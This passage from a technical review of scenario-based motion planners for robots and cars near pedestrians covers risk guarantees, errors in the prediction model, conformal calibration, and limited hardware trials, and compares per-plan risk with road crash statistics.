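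This planner extends DRA-MPPI by including uncertainty about the robot's own position, which it calculates once per cycle and uses for all candidate trajectories. It was tested in a simulated corridor, 6 metres wide and 40 metres long, with no landmarks, so the robot's position estimate drifts. In dense crowds, its success rate was nearly 28% higher than that of earlier Monte Carlo MPPI planners, and it had the shortest travel times.

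The results show that overconfident estimates lead to collisions and that underconfident ones can make the robot freeze. Extreme underconfidence can also make the robot reckless, an effect known as probability dilution. Suppose a planner wants to drive through the exact point where it expects a pedestrian to be, and a collision occurs within 0.5 m. The collision risk is 75% if the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction, 12% if it is 1 m, and 3% if it is 2 m. A planner with a 5% limit at each step would consider the point safe in the 2 m case because its prediction is so uncertain.

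A scenario planner that avoids every sample, by contrast, would have to go around that point or stop, because with a standard deviation of 2 m, about 38 of 1,237 sampled pedestrians would be within 0.5 m of it. Avoiding every sample therefore protects the robot when predictions are too vague, though it wastes road space when they are good.

### Guarantees and caution compared

Scenario planners also provide a risk bound before the robot moves. The bound covers the optimised plan without any test beyond the samples used to find it, provided the number of support scenarios stays within its limit. CC-VPSTO needs new samples for such a guarantee, and the other planners compared here do not offer one for the finished plan.

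| Planner | Guarantee for the finished plan | Samples per plan | Computing time | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Horizon MPC | 5% for the whole plan with 99% confidence | 1,237 to 1,351 futures | 29 ms in one of its own tests, 54 to 75 ms in those of Trevisan and colleagues | Highest plan risk about 1%, a fifth to a quarter of the limit |
| CC-VPSTO | Risk limit for the whole plan, if the plan passes a test on new samples | 100 futures on a real robot arm | About 330 ms on that arm's desktop processor | Mean 44% of a 5% limit with 100 samples, 79% with 1,000 |
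| MMD-OPT | None | 100 futures per obstacle, reduced to between 5 and 50 | 15 to 33 ms on a desktop GPU | No limit set |
| Hilbert-space planner of 2023 | None | 100 futures, reduced to 10 | 26 ms on a laptop GPU | No limit set; 2.8% of new futures collide |
| DRA-MPPI | None; it checks 5% per step on each candidate, not on their average | 20,000 points per time step | 97 to 119 ms | Highest current-step risk 40% to 80% of the limit |

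The times for MMD-OPT and the Hilbert-space planner exclude the prediction network, which takes longer than either planner. The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't give a precise ranking of the planners. CC-VPSTO used a high share of its allowance in a test with one stationary obstacle and a single plan, whereas Safe Horizon MPC used about 1% in a moving crowd, where one plan has to satisfy constraints from many directions.

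The newer wait-and-judge theorem requires 459 samples for nine support scenarios. Even with that number, the mean risk of Safe Horizon MPC would be at most 9/460, or about 2%, less than half the limit.

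## Prediction errors and physical trials

In most simulations so far, researchers gave the planner the exact distribution of the pedestrians' motion. On a street, a planner has only its prediction model's estimate of that distribution. The theorem holds for whichever distribution supplied the samples, so if a neural network generates them, the guarantee covers the network's predictions. Researchers could instead use independent recordings to certify the plan against real traffic.

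### How model error adds to the risk

Let P be the true distribution of futures and $\hat P$ the model's. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$
\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)=\sup_A\,\lvert P(A)-\hat P(A)\rvert .
$$

One such event is that the future collides with plan x. If the total variation distance is at most η, the plan's true risk V exceeds its modelled risk $\hat V$ by at most η:

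$$
V(x)\;\le\;\hat V(x)+\eta\;\le\;\varepsilon+\eta .
$$

The second inequality holds with confidence 1 − β, as before. The model's error therefore adds to the allowed risk, and drawing more samples from the same model does not reduce that error.

Suppose the model gives a 2% chance that a pedestrian steps off the kerb, while the true chance is 10%, and the model is otherwise correct. The distance between the modelled and true distributions is 8 percentage points, so a plan certified at 5% could have a true risk of up to 13%. A plan that collides whenever the pedestrian steps out has a modelled risk of 2%, which is within the 5% limit, but a true risk of 10%.

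Safe Horizon MPC would rarely return such a plan. About 25 of its 1,237 samples would show the pedestrian stepping out, and the plan has to avoid nearly all of them. If one of the 25 is a support scenario, the plan still collides in about 4% of the futures in which the pedestrian steps out. Its risk from this behaviour is then 0.08% under the model and 0.4% in reality. Avoiding every sample thus protects the robot when the model gives a behaviour the wrong probability, but not when the model never generates the behaviour, however large N is.

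Errors in position have a similar effect. Suppose a pedestrian's predicted position has a standard deviation of 30 cm and the prediction is 10 cm too far from the robot. For a single position, the total variation distance is 13 percentage points, so if the allowed risk is 5%, the bound on the true risk is 18%. A robot that keeps exactly the margin for 5% would have a true risk of about 9.5%. The bound can become useless for whole trajectories, because the distance would be 54 percentage points if the same shift affected 20 steps with independent errors.

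Scarce data can cause errors even if the type of model is right. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour consider a planner that must stay above a Gaussian random number with probability 1 − ε and estimates the mean from samples. If the planner treats this estimate as exact, it breaks the chance constraint half the time, however many samples it has, because the estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high. The excess risk shrinks with more data. With 100 samples and ε = 5%, an estimate that is one standard error too low raises the risk only to 6.1%. To correct for this, they add a margin of about a third of a standard deviation for 100 samples and β = 0.001. The margin covers random errors in the estimate but not samples from the wrong distribution.

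ε + η is hard to use because nobody knows η. *A Partitioned Experience Method for Trajectory Prediction of Pedestrians*, a thesis from Delft, argues that the accuracy of a learnt distribution cannot be evaluated in practice. This is true of any single situation, because it happens only once, but over many recordings researchers can check whether events that a model gives a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. The usual accuracy scores do not test this, because they measure the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions.

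### Correcting a biased predictor with held-out data

A planner can measure its predictor's errors on recordings that were not used to build the predictor, then set a safety buffer based on those errors. Conformal methods do this with a guarantee. In the simplest version, one collects 1,000 cases, measures how far each prediction was from the actual position, and uses the 951st smallest error as the buffer. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so it exceeds the buffer with a probability of at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. The example of the car behind the truck uses the same symmetry argument for truck positions. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is bad, but the buffer is then large.

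*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends this idea to risk measures that account for the size of the error. Its main tests use the conditional value-at-risk of the worst 10% of errors, so the buffer has to cover their average. The algorithm gives those errors more weight, adds a worst-case allowance for the next, unseen case and searches for the smallest buffer that satisfies the limit. Before the vehicle drives off, the algorithm calculates a separate buffer for each of the ten prediction steps.

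They tested the method in simulation on a car that meets an obstacle moving towards it in a straight line. The predictor was deliberately wrong by 0.5 m in each coordinate, 0.71 m in total, and the true observation noise had a standard deviation of 5 cm. They used 1,000 trajectories to calibrate the buffers, 100 to estimate which errors belong to the worst tenth, and another 1,000 for the test drives.

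| | Sample-average planner, no calibration | Planner with conformal buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with an obstacle-constraint violation | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Drives that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average computing time | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

Eom and Ersal checked the risk constraint with 10,000 samples of the true observation noise and counted a drive as a violation if it broke the constraint at least once, whether or not it hit the obstacle. The planner with buffers violated the constraint in 6.0% of drives but avoided the obstacle every time. They attribute the remaining violations to the type of guarantee, which holds on average over all obstacle trajectories, while the check examines each trajectory separately.

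The planner behind the 52.9% figure estimated its risk by averaging over 100 predicted trajectories, not by solving a scenario program, so the figure does not measure how often a scenario planner would fail. A scenario planner with the same predictor would probably have failed too. If its samples had a standard deviation of 5 cm, the most extreme of 1,237 would lie only about 16 cm from their mean in any one direction, far too little to cover an error of 71 cm. The total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions would be practically 1, so ε + η would give no useful bound.

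The buffers take up road space. In a second test with stationary obstacles, the assumed position error was off by 1 m in each coordinate, and calibration produced a buffer of 2.25 m around obstacles with a radius of 2 m. The buffer extends equally in all directions, although the error was always in the same direction. By the same calculation, first shifting the predictions back by their average error would have reduced the buffer to about 1.1 m.

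The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Behaviour on icy pavements may differ from the summer behaviour used to calibrate a predictor. Eom and Ersal leave such changes to future work, and they have not tested the method on hardware. Their experiment is strong evidence that calibration can correct a large, constant bias, which is the easiest kind of error to correct.

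### Recorded trajectories as scenarios

A planner can also use recorded trajectories directly as its scenarios, without a prediction model. De Groot and colleagues suggested this for Safe Horizon MPC, and De Groot, Sridharan and colleagues (2024) built such a planner in *Probabilistic Motion Planning and Prediction via Partitioned Scenario Replay*. Their planner sorts the recordings by context, because replaying every recorded trajectory around every pedestrian would make it very cautious. For example, it would have to allow for a strolling pedestrian to sprint.

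1. The planner stores each observed trajectory together with what it could see beforehand, here the pedestrian's last three velocities and current speed.
2. It divides the recordings into partitions with similar contexts, each with at least N trajectories.
3. While driving, it finds the partition that matches each pedestrian's current context and replays N of its trajectories from the pedestrian's position.
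4. It solves the scenario program with these trajectories as scenarios.

The resulting guarantee applies to real pedestrians whose context falls in the same partition, provided that the recordings are independent, and it is again an average. If 4% of the pedestrians in a partition are looking at their phones and always walk into the robot's path, a plan that ignores them has a risk of 4% averaged over the partition, but 100% for each of those pedestrians. A finer partition would separate them but would require more recordings.

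On ETH/UCY, a standard collection of pedestrian recordings, the replayed trajectories were on average 0.33 m from the actual positions, compared with 0.19 m for Trajectron++ and 0.58 m for Social GAN, an older neural network. De Groot and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the guarantee, which also has to cover unlikely outcomes. Replay is much faster. Retrieving 528 trajectories for each of eight pedestrians took 0.94 milliseconds, whereas they estimate that Trajectron++ takes roughly 100 milliseconds just to produce its distribution.

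The recordings may not be as independent as the theorem requires. In their robot experiment, De Groot and colleagues saved a trajectory every ten steps to make the samples independent. But each trajectory covers 3 seconds and ten steps last at most 1 second, so successive recordings of the same person overlap by at least two thirds. This makes the effective number of samples smaller than the number stored, and the true guarantee weaker than the stated one.

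### Scarce data and road users who react

The replay planner used ε = 0.25, five times the usual limit, with β = 0.01 and at most five support scenarios. These values require 101 trajectories per partition. With ε = 0.05, the same formula requires 781, because the sample size grows roughly as 1/ε.

Traffic situations differ in far more ways than a pedestrian's recent speed. A planner that distinguished ten features with two values each, such as rain or no rain, a crosswalk or none, and a child or an adult, would face 1,024 situations. It would need about 800,000 independent recordings for a 5% risk limit, most of them from rare situations. One public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, recorded during about five hours of driving in a German city, contains 45 processed pedestrian tracks. Even if all 45 were independent examples of one situation with a single support scenario, a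 planner could certify a risk limit no lower than 9.7% with 99% confidence.

A larger fleet could collect the data, but recordings show how people behaved around the vehicles that recorded them. The theorem requires a distribution fixed before the planner chooses its plan. De Groot and colleagues acknowledge that the samples in Safe Horizon MPC can include pedestrians who make way for the robot, but that the distribution cannot depend on the plan the optimiser is still computing.

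In traffic, the distribution of other road users' behavior depends on the plan. Suppose a pedestrian crosses with a probability of 10% if the car holds its speed and 60% if it slows down. A planner whose scenarios come from cars that held their speed would underestimate the chance of a crossing by 50 percentage points for any plan that slows down. The bound ε + η still applies if η is the largest distance, over all plans the planner might choose, between the sampled distribution and the distribution under that plan, but a reaction this strong makes the bound too large to be useful. Reactions can also make traffic safer than the model predicts, because people usually step aside or brake to avoid a collision. A planner that ignores this may wait for a gap that other drivers would have opened for it.

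*Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles for Interacting With Pedestrians* (Jekl, Dabčević et al., 2025) presents a planner for crosswalks without signals and a model of a pedestrian who reacts to the car. The planner samples the pedestrian's acceleration from a fixed distribution and chooses the car's acceleration so that the car and pedestrian do not meet at the crosswalk in any sample. The simulated pedestrian estimates the car's speed and distance with some error, judges how likely the car is to yield, and then crosses or waits, but can change its decision on the way.

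Jekl and colleagues fitted this pedestrian model to drone recordings from a German intersection, and its position differed from the recorded one by 0.16 m on average. The test is more demanding than one in which pedestrians follow the planner's own distribution, because the car's speed influences whether the pedestrian crosses. It is still a simulation, though, and they fitted the model only to encounters between one pedestrian and one vehicle. In an earlier test with a simpler pedestrian model, changing one weight in the training of the car's controller let the pedestrian go first in almost every run. The designer's settings therefore influence the behaviour that the scenarios are supposed to represent.

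### Trials with physical robots

Physical trials could show whether these errors matter in practice, but few exist. De Groot and colleagues tested S-MPCC on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which followed the centre line of a road while two pedestrians crossed its path. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and the pedestrians. The planner predicted that the pedestrians would keep a constant velocity, with truncated Gaussian noise. The paper shows snapshots of one run, in which the robot avoids both pedestrians, but does not give the number of runs.

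The trial of the replay planner lasted 45 minutes and also used a Jackal and marker-based tracking. The robot drove from corner to corner with a target speed of 2 m/s while pedestrians walked from one side to the other. It started without any recordings and repartitioned its data whenever the database had grown by 10%. By the end, the partitions separated regular walking, fast walking and starting from a standstill. De Groot and colleagues show three trajectories, in which the robot passes between two pedestrians, passes in front of them, and evades a pedestrian who turns towards it. They report that the robot navigated successfully, but give no count of crossings, collisions or near misses.

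These trials show that the planners can run on a real robot fast enough to steer it around people, but they provide almost no evidence about the collision rate. At 95% confidence, one run without a collision is compatible with a collision rate of up to 95% per run, and three such runs with a rate of up to 63%. It takes 59 runs without a collision to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

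Even a count of collisions would not test the theorem, because a robot that replans can avoid most of the collisions in its earlier plans. A better test would compare each stored plan with what the pedestrians did over the next 3 seconds and count how often the robot would have hit someone had it followed that plan. At 20 plans per second, the 45-minute trial probably produced about 54,000 plans, but they cover at most 900 separate 3-second periods. If considerably more than a quarter of the plans had failed this test, the guarantee would not have held for these pedestrians.

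Motion capture also gives the planner nearly exact positions for everyone, whereas a car's sensors may miss a child behind a parked van, and an undetected pedestrian appears in none of the car's scenarios. The pedestrians in the replay trial were following instructions on an open floor, and a small robot can stop much more quickly than a car.

There is little other evidence from hardware. The abstract of Safe Horizon MPC mentions a mobile robot and an autonomous vehicle, but both are simulated in the 2023 version. CC-VPSTO, the planner that permits a limited number of sampled collisions, has run on a real robot arm, which is a useful test of its speed but not of its behaviour in traffic.

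There is no public evidence that any road vehicle in commercial service uses a scenario program with its guarantee for planning. Companies that operate driverless cars publish little about their planning software, so some may use sampled futures in a similar way without saying so.

### Risk per plan and crashes per mile

An allowed risk of 5% per four-second plan looks far too high compared with road statistics. A car at 30 miles per hour covers a thirtieth of a mile in four seconds, so if each such stretch really carried a 5% risk, the car would average 1.5 collisions per mile. Police in the United States record about six million crashes a year over more than three trillion vehicle-miles, or roughly two per million miles. The first rate is about 750,000 times the second.

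To match the road statistics through ε alone, ε would have to be about 7 in 100 million per plan. For a planner with 20 decision variables and β = 10⁻⁶, the simple formula then gives about a billion scenarios per plan. No planner could process that many in time, and the result would still depend on the prediction model being accurate to within a few parts in 100 million.

The figure of 1.5 collisions per mile is not a prediction, because ε is an upper limit, nobody is near the car for most of a journey, and the car usually replans before it reaches the dangerous part of a plan. No fixed factor can convert a plan's risk into collisions per mile. In the closed-loop simulations, Safe Horizon MPC collided with pedestrians who could turn suddenly, while a planner with far riskier plans had no collisions among pedestrians who kept walking straight.

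The two rates also count different events. A planner counts a collision whenever the discs around a vehicle and a pedestrian overlap in the model, even slightly. Police statistics leave out many minor collisions but include crashes that no plan could have prevented, such as a stationary car being hit from behind. They also include crashes with causes outside the prediction model, such as brake failures and undetected obstacles.

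A crash rate per mile therefore has to come from driving, or from simulations that reproduce real traffic closely enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle has fewer than two crashes per million miles would take about 1.5 million miles of driving without a crash. The robot in the 45-minute trial could have covered at most 3.4 miles at its target speed.
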